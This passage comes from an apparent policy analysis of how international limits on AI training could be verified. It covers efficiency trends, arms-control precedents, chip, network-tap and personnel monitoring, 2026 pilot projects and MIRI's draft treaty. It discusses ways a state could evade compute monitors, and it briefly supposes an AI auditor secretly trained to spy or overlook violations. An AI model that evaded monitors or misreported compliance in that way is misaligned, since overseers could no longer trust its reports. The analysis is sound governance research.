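| Epoch AI | 10 times | 2 to 50 times | About 3 months |
| MIRI | 20 times | 2 to 200 times | About 3 months |

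The last column assumes steady progress at the rate shown. The estimates are not independent, since Anson Ho led the 2025 paper and wrote the newsletter, and MIRI used Epoch AI's figures for training compute. AI companies often do not publish how much compute they used, and benchmarks become too easy within a year or two, so researchers have few models to compare. Most of the wide range that Ho and colleagues report comes from differences between three generations of a single model family, Meta's Llama. Epoch AI suspects that much of the progress comes from better training data, including data that larger models generated.

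Efficiency may improve much more slowly for small training runs than for large ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested the main innovations of the past decade and surveyed others. They could explain less than a hundredfold gain at small scale between 2012 and 2023, against an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold overall. Most of the gain seemed to come from methods that work better the more compute a developer uses. If so, it may take longer than the headline rates imply before dangerous training needs only a handful of chips. But their experiments stopped at about 10¹⁸ FLOP, so they had to extrapolate a long way. Also, a cheater who cuts a run from 10²⁶ FLOP to a third of that is still working at a very large scale, where efficiency may improve faster.

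Efficiency gains can also make a dangerous run legal. If the agreement covered runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would fall below the threshold in about two years if efficiency tripled each year, or in one year if it rose tenfold. Barnett (2026) concludes in *The Closing Window* that governments would have to keep lowering the threshold and, as Scher also argues, would probably need to restrict some AI research. Daley points to another gap, which is that a developer can make a finished model more capable without a new training run by letting it compute for longer on each problem.

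Daley's agreement has some protection against this because legally trained models would keep improving. The report that estimates efficiency gains of two to six times also says that compute for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. By the time a secret run could match today's models with little compute, both countries might openly have better ones. A cheater who wanted a lead would have to train a still larger model, which would be harder to hide.

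A pause would remove that protection, because the most advanced permitted model would stay the same while the means of surpassing it improved. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. At the start, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to catch up. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so after two years the follower would need only 5.74 months. As the time to respond shrinks, deterring cheating takes more monitoring, until monitoring costs more than the pause is worth to one of the parties.

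In Gan's example this happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the pause to 31.8 months, while doubling it would rule out an agreement from the start. A follower with as many chips as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. These dates depend on an invented scenario and assumed national interests, so they are not forecasts. But if chip stocks keep growing during a pause, checks that are adequate on the first day may not be two years later. A government that waits until compliance can be verified would therefore still need a plan to keep improving the checks, and might do well to limit the number of chips too.

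### Transparency and security

Gan counts the expense of monitoring but not the secrets it might reveal. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) consider those secrets the main obstacle to arms control. In their model, one state may arm in secret and another may respond by arming or going to war, unless the two agree on a deal. Monitoring must be good enough to deter the first state from cheating (the transparency requirement), but it must not reveal so much that the second state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal (the security requirement).

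The transparency requirement sets a minimum level of access and the security requirement sets a maximum. If the minimum is above the maximum, no deal will work, even if both states would be better off without an arms race. Suppose an inspected country could safely allow only enough access to give its rival a 50 per cent chance of timely detection. That would be enough to deter a cheater with *G* = 1, which requires a 17 per cent chance, but not one with *G* = 10, which requires 67 per cent.

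Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed nothing except compliance, a deal would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat, because a state could keep opening up until its rival was bound to notice any violation. A large prize for cheating therefore rules out an agreement only if inspections would also reveal secrets that the rival could exploit. Defenders of verification-first are wrong if they think the prize is enough by itself.

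Iraq shows what can happen when the two requirements conflict. Iraq had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to a fear that the United States would use inspectors' findings to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections Iraq allowed could not convince other countries that it had disarmed, and the United States invaded in 2003. Between the world wars, France wanted inspections of German arms, but Britain resisted them because inspectors would also have discovered British weaknesses. The great powers did limit large warships, which their intelligence services could count without inspections.

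The conflict is worse when the forbidden activity is small, quick, possible at many sites or easy to mistake for civilian work. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) calls this last property low distinguishability. The conflict is also worse when the site contains other secrets. Coe and Vaynman contrast making nuclear material with turning it into a weapon. A few large plants make the material slowly, and inspectors can visit them without seeing much else. A state could assemble a weapon at any of its military bases, which are full of things it wants to hide. A large AI training run is a big operation, like making nuclear material, but its site contains other secrets, as a military base does.

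Coe and Vaynman think domestic opposition to arms control comes mostly from this trade-off, since hawks object when a rival will not accept enough monitoring. The test-ban record only partly supports their view. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff had objections to a comprehensive ban that no number of inspections could have resolved, which fits better with Gallagher's view that politics sets the standard for verification.

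### Daley's feedback loop

Better technology might ease the trade-off by letting inspectors learn more about compliance from less access. Daley agrees, but points out that the same technology also helps them learn about everything else. Brief reports on chip use could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and patterns of outages could show how reliable a country's computing is. An analyst who combined such reports with satellite images, electricity use, hiring and scientific publications might work out when the next model was due. The inspected country must also consider what future AI systems could extract from the records it hands over today.

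The inspected country therefore releases less data, which leaves its rival less sure that it is complying. Officials and politicians in the rival country, some of whom never wanted the agreement, cite this doubt to demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard requires more access, which makes the inspected country more afraid of spying. Better analysis speeds up the cycle, and Daley concludes that a technically stronger monitor can leave less room for agreement.

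New seismic data made the United States doubt the proposed nuclear test-ban network in 1959, but helped to reduce its demand for inspections by 1963. In 1987, the United States also cut back its plan for missile inspections. Better monitoring can therefore lead governments to ask for less inspection, particularly when they have to accept the same inspections themselves. AI data may be more sensitive than seismic data, however, because it could reveal more about the rest of a country's economy than a recording of an underground explosion does.

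Daley's main remedy is filterability, his name for keeping evidence of compliance separate from the host's other secrets. Before a device is used, a technical body would specify what else the device could reveal to an attacker with given abilities. Testers would measure how much leaked when someone repeated a question many times or combined the answers with other data. The rules would limit how long anyone could keep the records. Daley cites research that has measured and reduced such leaks, but only in six narrowly defined tasks. No filter can stop intelligence agencies from drawing conclusions from other sources.

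He also wants a fair way to test claims that a cheater could defeat the checks. The two sides would agree in advance on what kind of cheater to test against, disclose who paid for the tests, have others repeat them and publish the margin of error. A panel that both governments trusted would handle the sensitive parts and release its conclusions but not its methods, to avoid publishing instructions for cheating. Opponents would then find it harder to present every imaginable trick as proof that verification is hopeless, though the findings would not resolve the dispute if either government distrusted the panel.

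Joint tests could begin before any treaty negotiations. Daley models them on the work of the test ban's Group of Scientific Experts, but he thinks AI cannot wait two decades for similar work. He proposes short rounds of testing that laboratories, chip makers, cloud companies, security agencies and independent scientists would revise as the technology changed. The testing could start with unofficial exercises or separate national ones. He expects all these measures to slow the feedback loop without ending it.

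To save time, Daley would also have chips produce evidence during a run, and would add a fast procedure for challenging suspicious activity. If that cut detection from 90 days to 20, a government that still needed 60 days to respond would finish in 80, soon enough to stop the 96-day run. This would help only with chips in the monitoring system. The time needed to detect a hidden cluster would depend on intelligence agencies and informants.

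## The research programme for AI verification and the speed of AI

A government that wanted to monitor a rival's AI training today could use spies, reward informants and, if the rival agreed, send inspectors and interview staff. It could not yet rely on devices that check computing without exposing the owner's secrets, because nobody has shown that a complete system of this kind can withstand a determined attacker. The case for making limits wait depends on how long those devices would take to build and whether AI would have changed too much by then for them to work.

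Baker and colleagues group possible verification methods into six layers, three based on hardware and three on people. Each layer contains similar methods that together cover both declared and hidden computing, so a complete layer could verify an agreement by itself. They interviewed 18 experts and looked for ways a hostile state might defeat each method.

### Monitoring the chips

The most precise evidence would come from security features inside the AI chips. Secure boot ensures that a chip runs only approved system software. That software could make the chip sign a certificate for each job, recording which code and data produced a model. Confidential Computing lets two parties feed encrypted data into a program that both have read in advance. Inspectors could use it to test a rival's model without showing the owner their questions, and they would learn only whether the model passed. The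 UK AI Security Institute has used existing versions of this feature to run confidential safety tests with the AI company Anthropic.

Chips could also be designed to stop working without a regularly renewed licence, which would soon make a hidden cluster useless. But whoever issued the licences could shut down a rival's data centres, so governments might want several parties to approve any decision to withhold a licence.

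Inspectors would have to trust chips that the inspected state controls and may have designed. Chip security features have a poor record. A graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module in 2020, and Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across technologies of this type from Intel and its competitor AMD. Engineers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw in a finished chip, and replacing four million of Nvidia's H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

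Network taps avoid this problem by leaving the AI chips unchanged. A tap copies a random sample of the data passing between chips or servers, and a separate computer checks whether the traffic fits the work that the owner declared. Inspectors could fit taps to existing data centres, and both governments could examine the design beforehand. However, the fastest links between chips run through proprietary parts, some packaged with the chips, and manufacturers would have to redesign those parts before a tap could record all the traffic. Taps placed farther from the chips miss more of it. Researchers lack a complete method for proving from the traffic that a cluster did only the declared work, and inspectors cannot read encrypted traffic unless the owner shares the key.

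The remaining hardware layer uses analog sensors, which measure power use, temperature or electromagnetic signals. Inspectors use the readings to estimate how much computing the chips did, then compare that with how much the declared jobs should have taken. An owner could invent some of those jobs, so inspectors also rerun randomly chosen pieces of them on a small cluster that both sides trust. The inspectors supply and guard its machines, and the owner controls what information leaves it. If the reruns match and the totals agree, little computing is left over for a secret run.

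The totals can also disagree for innocent reasons, since developers often repeat calculations to save memory. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart give the example of chips that perform 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations during a run that the owner reports as 10²⁵. Inspectors who accepted repeated calculations as the explanation without checking could miss a secret run half the size of the declared one. An owner might also write code that defeats the partial reruns, and researchers do not yet have reliable tests for this. Precise readings could require millions of sensors, one for every chip.

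Taps and sensors cannot reveal a cluster where nobody has installed them. To find hidden clusters, inspectors could track random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction. Tracing chips that companies have already sold would be harder.

### Relying on people

Large AI projects are hard to keep secret partly because they involve so many people. Published credits list 287 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. A whistleblower programme could let employees see some of what their employer has declared and meet inspectors regularly in person, so that they could report a lie without having to risk approaching a stranger. It could also pay them. Wasil and colleagues point to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties their information leads to. Three people who exposed the misuse of customers'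 money at the bank Merrill Lynch shared $83 million.

Reporting a bank is much safer than reporting one's own government, however, as the long silence around the Soviet germ-weapons programme showed.

Interviews can draw out information that employees do not mean to reveal. Inspectors ask many employees the same narrow questions and look for conflicting answers, though a small group that had rehearsed its story might pass. Better lie detectors would help, but Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing them because governments could abuse them.

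National intelligence agencies can recruit sources, intercept messages and break into computers without the cooperation of the state they are monitoring. They can also look for the buildings and the power that AI requires. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts. But satellites are unlikely to distinguish an AI data centre from an ordinary one, and about 500 data centres worldwide had a capacity above 10 megawatts in 2023. A government that learned of a violation from a spy might also struggle to convince other countries of it without endangering the source.

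Baker and colleagues conclude that all three personnel-based layers, including whistleblower programmes, could provide some assurance with relatively little preparation. They also judge that a cheater could probably get around the technical layers, and no pilot project has yet overturned that judgement.

The assurance that people alone could provide depends on whether the three layers fail independently. If informants, interviews and intelligence each had an independent 30 per cent chance of exposing a violation in time, together they would catch 66 per cent of violations, almost enough to deter the more strongly tempted cheater in the worked example. But a state could weaken all three at once by giving the work to a few loyal people and watching them closely, which would bring the combined chance much nearer to 30 per cent than 66.

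### How long the missing tools would take

Scher and Thiergart published rough time estimates for dozens of verification tools in November 2024. They found that the vast majority would need years of research before anyone could use them, though physical inspections could begin immediately. They also thought engineers could design and test one version of a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG) in under two years, and then fit it to existing chips. A FlexHEG is a secure processor in a tamper-resistant case, attached to an AI chip. It checks the chip's work against agreed rules and can disable the chip if someone interferes with it.

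| Tool | Estimated time to design and put into use |
|---|---|
| Register of AI chips, their owners and locations | Less than 1 year |
| Informants, interviews and spies | Less than 1 year |
| Joint monitoring of what enters and leaves data centres | Less than 2 years |
| Limits on data links between groups of chips | 1 to 2 years |
| Sensors for chip activity | 1 to 3 years |
| Remote checks on a chip's location | 2 to 4 years |
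| Rerunning parts of declared jobs | 1 to 5 years |
| FlexHEG devices | 2 to 5 years |
| Data centre that both sides trust | 1 to 6 years |
| Blocking the operations used in training | 2 to 15 years, if possible at all |

The longer figure for FlexHEGs probably reflects the time needed to manufacture and install them.

These estimates are for years of intense effort, which has hardly begun. Scher and Thiergart assume political will comparable to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. They call their assumptions very optimistic and have low confidence in most of the figures. A tool they rate as moderately difficult might require up to 200 experts working for a year. Baker and colleagues report that grants for FlexHEG research came to $4.1 million in 2024, enough to pay about 20 experts $200,000 each. Nearly two years have passed since the estimates appeared, but at that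 level of spending the device estimated to take two years is unlikely to be ready.

Recent designs try to save time by avoiding the hardest problems. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), a working paper published by MIRI, proposes a system that engineers could quickly fit to existing data centres. Rival states would not need to agree on a chip that both trust, a requirement that slows many other plans. Network taps would collect the evidence, and the owner would commit to a record of the cluster's work before knowing which parts inspectors would examine. Inspectors would then check random samples on machines with no outside connection. The system never relies solely on tamper-evident seals and signing keys in the hardware to defend against counterfeits.

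Another 2026 paper, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, describes how the recording could work. Optical splitters, which have no electronics to tamper with, copy the light in a cluster's cables. The system stores a fingerprint of the data, a short code that would change if anyone later altered the record. Another device removes messages that an owner might hide in the timing of signals or the labels on data packets. The cluster could still run a secret job, but the results could not leave through the tapped cables without being recorded. Guards would have to stop people from carrying the results out by hand.

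The paper estimates that a small team of engineers could develop a demonstration device in a few months. That is much shorter than the estimates from 2024, but a demonstration device is much easier to build than one that thousands of data centres could use and that a hostile state could not defeat.

### The pilots of 2026

Two companies are now building such systems around AI chips. Amodo is fitting network taps to a rack of Nvidia H200 chips so that it can rerun samples of their work. It hopes to make several kinds of claim provable, such as that a cluster is only running models, not training them, that a company is using a model that passed agreed tests, or that a training run follows approved code and data. It is also studying power use, tap design and ways to prove that a machine's memory has been wiped, which would make it harder to keep an undeclared model there between checks. An early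 attempt to wipe a rack appears to have taken about 24 hours and left more than 100 terabytes untouched.

The start-up Lucid Computing is concentrating on testing verification equipment against attack. Lucid's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project at a government-funded research institute, using two servers with eight H100s each. The verification equipment is meant to establish where the chips are, what work they are doing and which model they have loaded. The institute's own experts will decide how to try to defeat it, without showing Lucid the plan in advance, and both sides have agreed to publish the results even if the equipment fails.

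Lucid Computing has announced targets but no results. It wants to detect any unauthorised movement of the chips and any network traffic above an agreed level, and to fix every serious vulnerability that the attackers find. It also aims to estimate computing from power use with an error of at most 10 per cent. An error of that size would be less than the work of two chips in a group of 16, but it could be the work of 10,000 in a cluster of 100,000. The cheater in the worked example needed that many to complete a large run in 289 days. Random errors would partly cancel out across a large cluster, but an error that affected every server in the same way would not.

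Lucid says this is "not a treaty-grade verification stack". Nobody knows how to extend it from two servers to 100,000 chips, and it cannot check chips that the owner has not declared. Lucid also cites a progress report by Amodo. The report found that the underlying algorithms had advanced significantly, but almost everything needed to turn them into working systems had not. Server security, physical audits and proof that taps have been installed correctly were all behind schedule. Attack tests on recomputation (rerunning declared work) had not started. Neither company has much reason to exaggerate the remaining work, except perhaps to attract funding.

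Published research outside the pilots has produced mixed results. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) identified nearly all hidden training from simple chip readings, but missed more than half of one kind of it when the cheater knew exactly how the detector worked. *Whitebox evasion is the baseline for GPU workload verification*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this is the case that matters for a treaty. Rival states would both insist on examining the detector, so the cheater would always know how it worked. The states could still keep the timing of each check secret.

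### How quickly AI is moving

The research organisation METR measures AI progress by the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put this at 60 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for its later Claude Opus 4.5. Over the whole period since 2019, task length had doubled about every seven months. More recent estimates of the doubling time are mostly close to four months. One of these, from the UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), is 4.2 months, based on tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time.

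The difference matters a great deal over a two-year research project:

- doubling every seven months multiplies task length by 2^(24/7), or about 11
- doubling every four months multiplies it by 2^(24/4), or 64

At the slower rate, a system that could do 16 hours of skilled work at the start could do about a month of full-time work by the end, or about half a year at the faster rate. METR's January table implied an even shorter doubling time of 89 days since 2024, which would make task length grow nearly 300-fold in two years.

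But METR can no longer measure the best models properly, so its measurements cannot show whether the four-month rate is continuing. In May 2026 it put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks do not give reliable results above that length. A correction in March had reduced the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent. The tasks are also mostly in software, and a model that succeeds half the time may still be too unreliable for real work.

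A 64-fold increase in the length of tasks AI can complete does not make a verification tool 64 times worse. A camera that counts chips, for example, works just as well however capable the models on those chips become. Longer tasks affect verification indirectly. AI that can do weeks of engineering reduces the number of employees who might report a secret project, although Baker and colleagues expect that people would still build data centres and manage the work. Such AI may also find flaws in monitoring devices that human attackers would miss, and it increases the benefit of cheating, so the same devices have to meet a higher standard.

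### Which tools would become obsolete

Distributed training, in which chips at many sites work together on one model, is the clearest threat to some of the quicker tools. One such tool would divide a data centre into groups of perhaps 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and slow links between groups. The slow links could carry the text that a finished model produces but not the much larger updates that chips exchange during ordinary training. Better distributed methods need to exchange less data, so they could make the limit on link speed useless even if the equipment worked perfectly. They could also allow a very large training run to be spread across sites of 5,000 chips each, so inspectors would have to watch many more places.

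Scher suggests that an agreement could prohibit research that could make the agreement harder to verify, such as work on decentralised training. This would keep verification tools effective for longer, but inspectors would have to find forbidden research as well as forbidden training runs, and research uses far fewer chips.

Models can also improve through heavier use after training, which a device that proves a cluster is not training cannot detect. The cluster's owner could run an existing model for longer on each problem, or use thousands of copies to do AI research. Small-scale use would also be hard to detect with sensors or informants, because it needs few people and falls within the sensors' margin of error. Baker and colleagues think chip features or taps might help by keeping a model encrypted everywhere except on monitored chips. Governments would have to start doing this before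 anyone stole or copied the model.

More efficient hardware weakens intelligence gathering more gradually. Computing per watt has been rising about 1.6-fold a year, according to Scher and Thiergart. At that rate, a cluster as powerful as 100,000 H100s would need about 51 megawatts after two years instead of 130, making it easier to hide. Better algorithms also make power meters and other sensors less reliable for verification, because a margin of error that is harmless today may later be large enough to hide a dangerous run.

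Tools that do not depend on a particular training method should stay useful for longer. An inspector who reruns part of a declared job uses the code the owner supplied, so a new training method may not require a new device. Registers of chips and records of network traffic also remain useful when algorithms change, and a FlexHEG could enforce a new rule after a software update. All these tools would eventually need changes, because new chips would need new equipment and cheaters would look for new tricks, but researchers could improve them without starting again. If governments have not yet decided what to limit, this is a reason to fund general tools first.

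### Can verification catch up?

This supports the critics' claim that some tools will be out of date when they arrive, especially those that need new chips. But more capable AI might also speed up the engineering. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI could help find flaws in chip designs and reduce the labour of formal verification (proving mathematically that software or hardware does only what it should). AI auditors could also examine a rival's code, report whether it complied and then have their memories erased, which is impossible with human inspectors.

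The gain would be smaller outside the laboratory. Suppose a two-year project consists of 12 months of research and 12 months of manufacturing and installation. If AI made the research three times faster and changed nothing else, the project would still take 16 months. Governments would also have to agree that neither had secretly trained the auditor to spy or overlook violations. Scher and Thiergart warn that it may be very difficult to build tools that highly capable AI cannot defeat, so AI may not help defenders more than attackers.

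A limit that both sides obeyed would also slow the AI development that makes verification tools obsolete, but only if it took effect before the tools were finished. In Gan's model, verified safety research by both countries would extend a pause from 18.9 months to 25.5, so research during a pause could help prolong it.

Verification may not have to keep up with AI indefinitely. Baker and colleagues doubt that any system could permanently prevent violations that need only a fixed amount of computing, because that computing keeps getting cheaper. They think inspectors could concentrate on the most advanced AI long enough for governments to understand it and prepare defences before it spreads. A tool that worked for three years could serve that purpose, whereas a permanent ban on a capability would need much more.

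Governments can also fund the research without accepting a limit. *Verification for International AI Governance* finds that work done now could reduce the cost of later agreements and the security concerns they raise. It concludes that research is unlikely to solve every problem, since governments would strongly resist detailed checks on AI in mobile weapons, for instance. *Whitebox evasion is the baseline for GPU workload verification*, a post by someone new to the field, proposes starting with power meters, taps and the readings that chips already provide, and improving them later. The post warns against letting immature technology become a "convenient excuse" for everyone to wait.

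That warning is fair for registers, interviews and simple monitoring, which need little research. It is less persuasive for limits that depend on detecting small or well-hidden violations, because current tools are too weak to do that.

### Evidence that the gap is closing

Results from determined attackers would be more informative than announcements of new devices. If experts who knew the full design of a verification system spent months trying to defeat it on a large cluster and failed, governments would have a reason to trust it. If they succeeded, engineers should be able to repair the weakness without replacing the chips, and the next attack should take longer. If later attacks succeeded just as quickly, that would suggest the defenders were not catching up.

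Governments should also look at how long engineers take to adapt a monitor to new hardware. If a company released a new chip every year and adapting the monitor to each one took 18 months, the newest chips would never be covered.

Even an excellent monitor would achieve little if too few chips had one. Analysts expected Nvidia to ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024, up from half a million the year before. If manufacturers sold two million AI chips a year and inspectors could fit monitors to only one million, the number of unmonitored chips would rise by a million every year.

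The chance of finding a hidden cluster is the hardest figure to establish, and research on taps and sensors will not provide it. A government could estimate it by secretly building a small cluster in its own country and timing how long its intelligence analysts took to find the cluster. It could run this test without a treaty or its rival's permission.

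## A draft treaty that would limit AI now

In November 2025 MIRI published a draft treaty that would limit AI using existing checks and improve those checks later. Scher and colleagues wrote the draft and have since revised it. They want to stop anyone from building superintelligence until there is a known way to do it safely, which they think could take decades. The draft is the most detailed limits-first proposal, with 15 articles and a commentary that gives precedents for them.

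### Who would join and what would be illegal

The United States and China would lead the treaty's coalition as the first members of its Executive Council, which could act only if both agreed. Each could also veto decisions of the Coalition Technical Body, whose staff would propose detailed rules and coordinate inspections. A treaty between these two countries alone would not last long. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if only the United States paused, and that another country would probably catch up in a couple of years if both paused. They expect nearly every other state to join, either to gain security and access to AI chips or to avoid sanctions. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear plants.

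The draft sets different rules for training runs of different sizes:

- Below 10²² FLOP, developers need no approval.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, they must report the run in advance, use only approved methods and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is illegal, though the technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.
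- Further training of a model that is older than the treaty is illegal above 10²³ FLOP.

DeepSeek-V3, which was close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so its developer could not legally repeat the run. The limit is this low because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and because better algorithms keep making models of a given size more capable. Companies could keep running their existing models. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 of those had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone can download many of them. Governments cannot stop people from using the downloadable models, but the fourth rule would let them stop large modifications.

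The draft also restricts research, since better algorithms would otherwise undo a cap on computing. The restrictions cover research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways of spreading training across unmonitored sites, more efficient AI chips and advances in chip manufacturing. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would stay legal. Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions know the basics of AI.

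### Gathering the chips

Governments would have to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips and bring it into a declared, monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Large data centres could stay where they were and remain privately owned. Owners of small clusters would have to move their chips to a monitored site and use them remotely. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

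An appendix to the draft gives a timetable that starts with the largest clusters. It also estimates how long each cluster would take to reach the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP if its chips ran at half their top speed.

| Size of cluster, in H100s | Deadline for registering it | Time it would need to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Day 1 | About 3 hours |
| 10,000 | Day 1 | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days |
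| 100 | Day 100 | 117 days |
| 16 | Year 2 | 2 years |

Except for the largest clusters, each deadline falls just before a cluster of that size could finish an illegal run started on the first day. The timetable does not quite match the treaty, which gives states 120 days to gather all the clusters it covers.

These deadlines run from the day the treaty enters into force, but the articles do not specify what must happen before then. A reluctant government could still refuse to ratify, but it could not cite a clause that delays the limits until better verification tools exist.

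Another appendix describes a possible route to the treaty in stages. The United States and China would begin with joint declarations, chip tracking and verification research. They would then notify each other of large training runs, much as in Daley's hypothetical agreement. In the third stage they would negotiate the limits and test ways of checking how chips are used. The limits would become binding only in the fourth stage, so even limits-first would involve some verification work before the limits took effect. But the route sets no standard that verification tools must meet before the governments can move to the next stage. It also sets no dates, so a government could linger in the early stages.

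### Access in place of devices

Nobody yet makes AI chips that can report their own use reliably enough to satisfy a rival state. Scher and colleagues accept an earlier estimate that engineers would need two to five years to develop the necessary security features, and more time to make new chips or refit old ones. Instead of waiting, they would put the chips at sites that people can monitor. Inspectors can count chips and read their serial numbers without trusting anything inside them. They would have continuous access to the sites and also use cameras, power meters and the owner's records.

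If the technical body decided that these checks were not good enough for some of the chips, the owner would have to switch those chips off, and inspectors would make sure they stayed off. This rule would give AI companies a strong reason to help develop better tools, because they would lose the use of those chips while the tools were inadequate. Verification-first lets them carry on as before in the meantime.

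Suppose an American company declares a data centre with 10,000 H100s, which it uses to run an existing chatbot. On the first day, American officials and foreign inspectors arrive to make sure no chips leave. They count the chips and compare the serial numbers with sales records. From then on, the company must give 14 days' notice before moving any chips, and inspectors may watch the move.

The company also declares what work the chips are doing. Inspectors compare the declaration with the site's power use, heat and network traffic, and rerun samples of the work. They may require slow links between groups of chips to hinder training. If the company later wants to train a new model with 10²³ FLOP, it must show inspectors its code and data, and both the American and the Chinese inspectors must approve the training run.

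The inspectors could be fairly sure how many chips the site had, but less sure what all of them were doing. If they could measure the site's computing only to within 10 per cent, the accuracy Lucid Computing hopes to reach with power readings, the company could hide the work of 1,000 chips. Those chips could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days, but at the same speed they would need more than three years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, the size of the secret run in the worked example. The low limit therefore makes up for some of the weakness of the checks, because a run becomes illegal long before it reaches that scale. At a site with 100,000 chips, the same error would let a company hide ten times as much computing, so the largest sites would need much more accurate checks or would have to switch off many of their chips.

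Even accurate measurements would not show what the chatbot was being asked to do. Scher and colleagues say it is much easier to verify whether someone is training a new model than whether an existing model is doing dangerous work, such as AI research.

Checks at this site also wouldn't reveal chips hidden elsewhere, which inspectors would have to find through intelligence, informants, sales records and searches. The draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. According to the commentary, such a cluster would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. But it would need only about 73 days to exceed the draft's limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training of an existing model. The draft also permits lighter checks at military and intelligence data centres, which would be an obvious place for a government to cheat.

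### Would it work today, and for how long?

Scher and colleagues believe their agreement would be "technically sufficient" to prevent superintelligence if governments implemented it today. They add that advances in AI could make the agreement less effective and that the political will for it does not yet exist.

Their commentary assumes that the computing needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, 16 chips that need two years to train a capability today would need about eight months a year from now and 81 days two years from now. At the tenfold rate that Epoch AI considers most likely, they would need 73 days a year from now. Progress may also come in jumps. The commentary cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the computing needed about sevenfold by itself. Another advance like that could weaken the treaty with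 little warning.

The research ban is supposed to prevent this but is the hardest part of the treaty to verify. According to an analysis of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 that Scher cites, developers limited to eight H100s could still have produced about half of the algorithmic innovations behind those models. Research on that scale would fall below every computing threshold in the draft, so only interviews, auditors, informants and spies could uncover it. The ban might still slow progress considerably, because most researchers obey the law and need to publish, raise money and find colleagues. It is less likely to stop a small state laboratory that needs none of these things.

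The claim that the treaty would be sufficient also depends on what existing models can do. In August 2025, according to the commentary, they did not obviously seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence, so controlling training was enough. But the length of the longest tasks that METR could measure reliably at least tripled between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, which it assessed in 2026. If models can now do a substantial part of AI research, inspectors would also have to check how people use them. Scher and colleagues repeated this claim in a 2026 conference version of the paper, but a treaty that would have been sufficient when they first made the claim may already need stronger checks.

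The claim that the draft is technically sufficient assumes political agreement, because replacing devices with access turns an engineering problem into a political one. The draft could be sufficient only if governments agreed to the most difficult part, which is letting rival inspectors into their data centres, giving up frontier research and searching their own countries for chips.

If the claim is still right, it reverses the argument of verification-first's defenders, who see waiting as cautious because better tools will make a later treaty safer. If inspectors could do the job now but not once dangerous models need fewer chips, waiting gives up a treaty that would have worked. It also gives governments time to build secret data centres, which Scher and colleagues think probably do not yet exist on a large scale. A limit on training also cannot prevent a dangerous model that has already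 been trained.

This reasoning depends heavily on whether checks would work now. If current checks are too weak, waiting does not give up a working treaty, though it may make a future one harder to verify. Better devices could also arrive before access loses its value. The case for acting quickly is therefore strongest for large declared data centres, where inspectors could do useful work immediately, and weakest for small-scale research, which they might miss however soon they started.

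### Access may be harder to get than better tools

The history of arms control suggests that states would resist the access the draft treaty requires. The monitors at Votkinsk stood outside the factory gates, New START allowed 18 inspections a year, and the Chemical Weapons Convention lets a host country take days to admit challenge inspectors. The draft treaty would put foreign inspectors inside private data centres and give them access to suspected secret sites within 24 hours. American nuclear power stations and slaughterhouses already have resident government inspectors, as the treaty's commentary points out, but those inspectors work for the American government. An American company would have much more to fear from Chinese inspectors.

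The revised draft does little to reduce that fear. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an apparently earlier version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would have the international agency keep information about declared training runs to itself unless it found a violation. Under the revised draft, the technical body would give the United States and China everything it received, unfiltered, which could include the code for every monitored run. That code would reveal fewer secrets than it would today, because permitted runs could use only approved methods. But sharing everything is still nearly the opposite of Daley's proposal to separate evidence of compliance from all other information.

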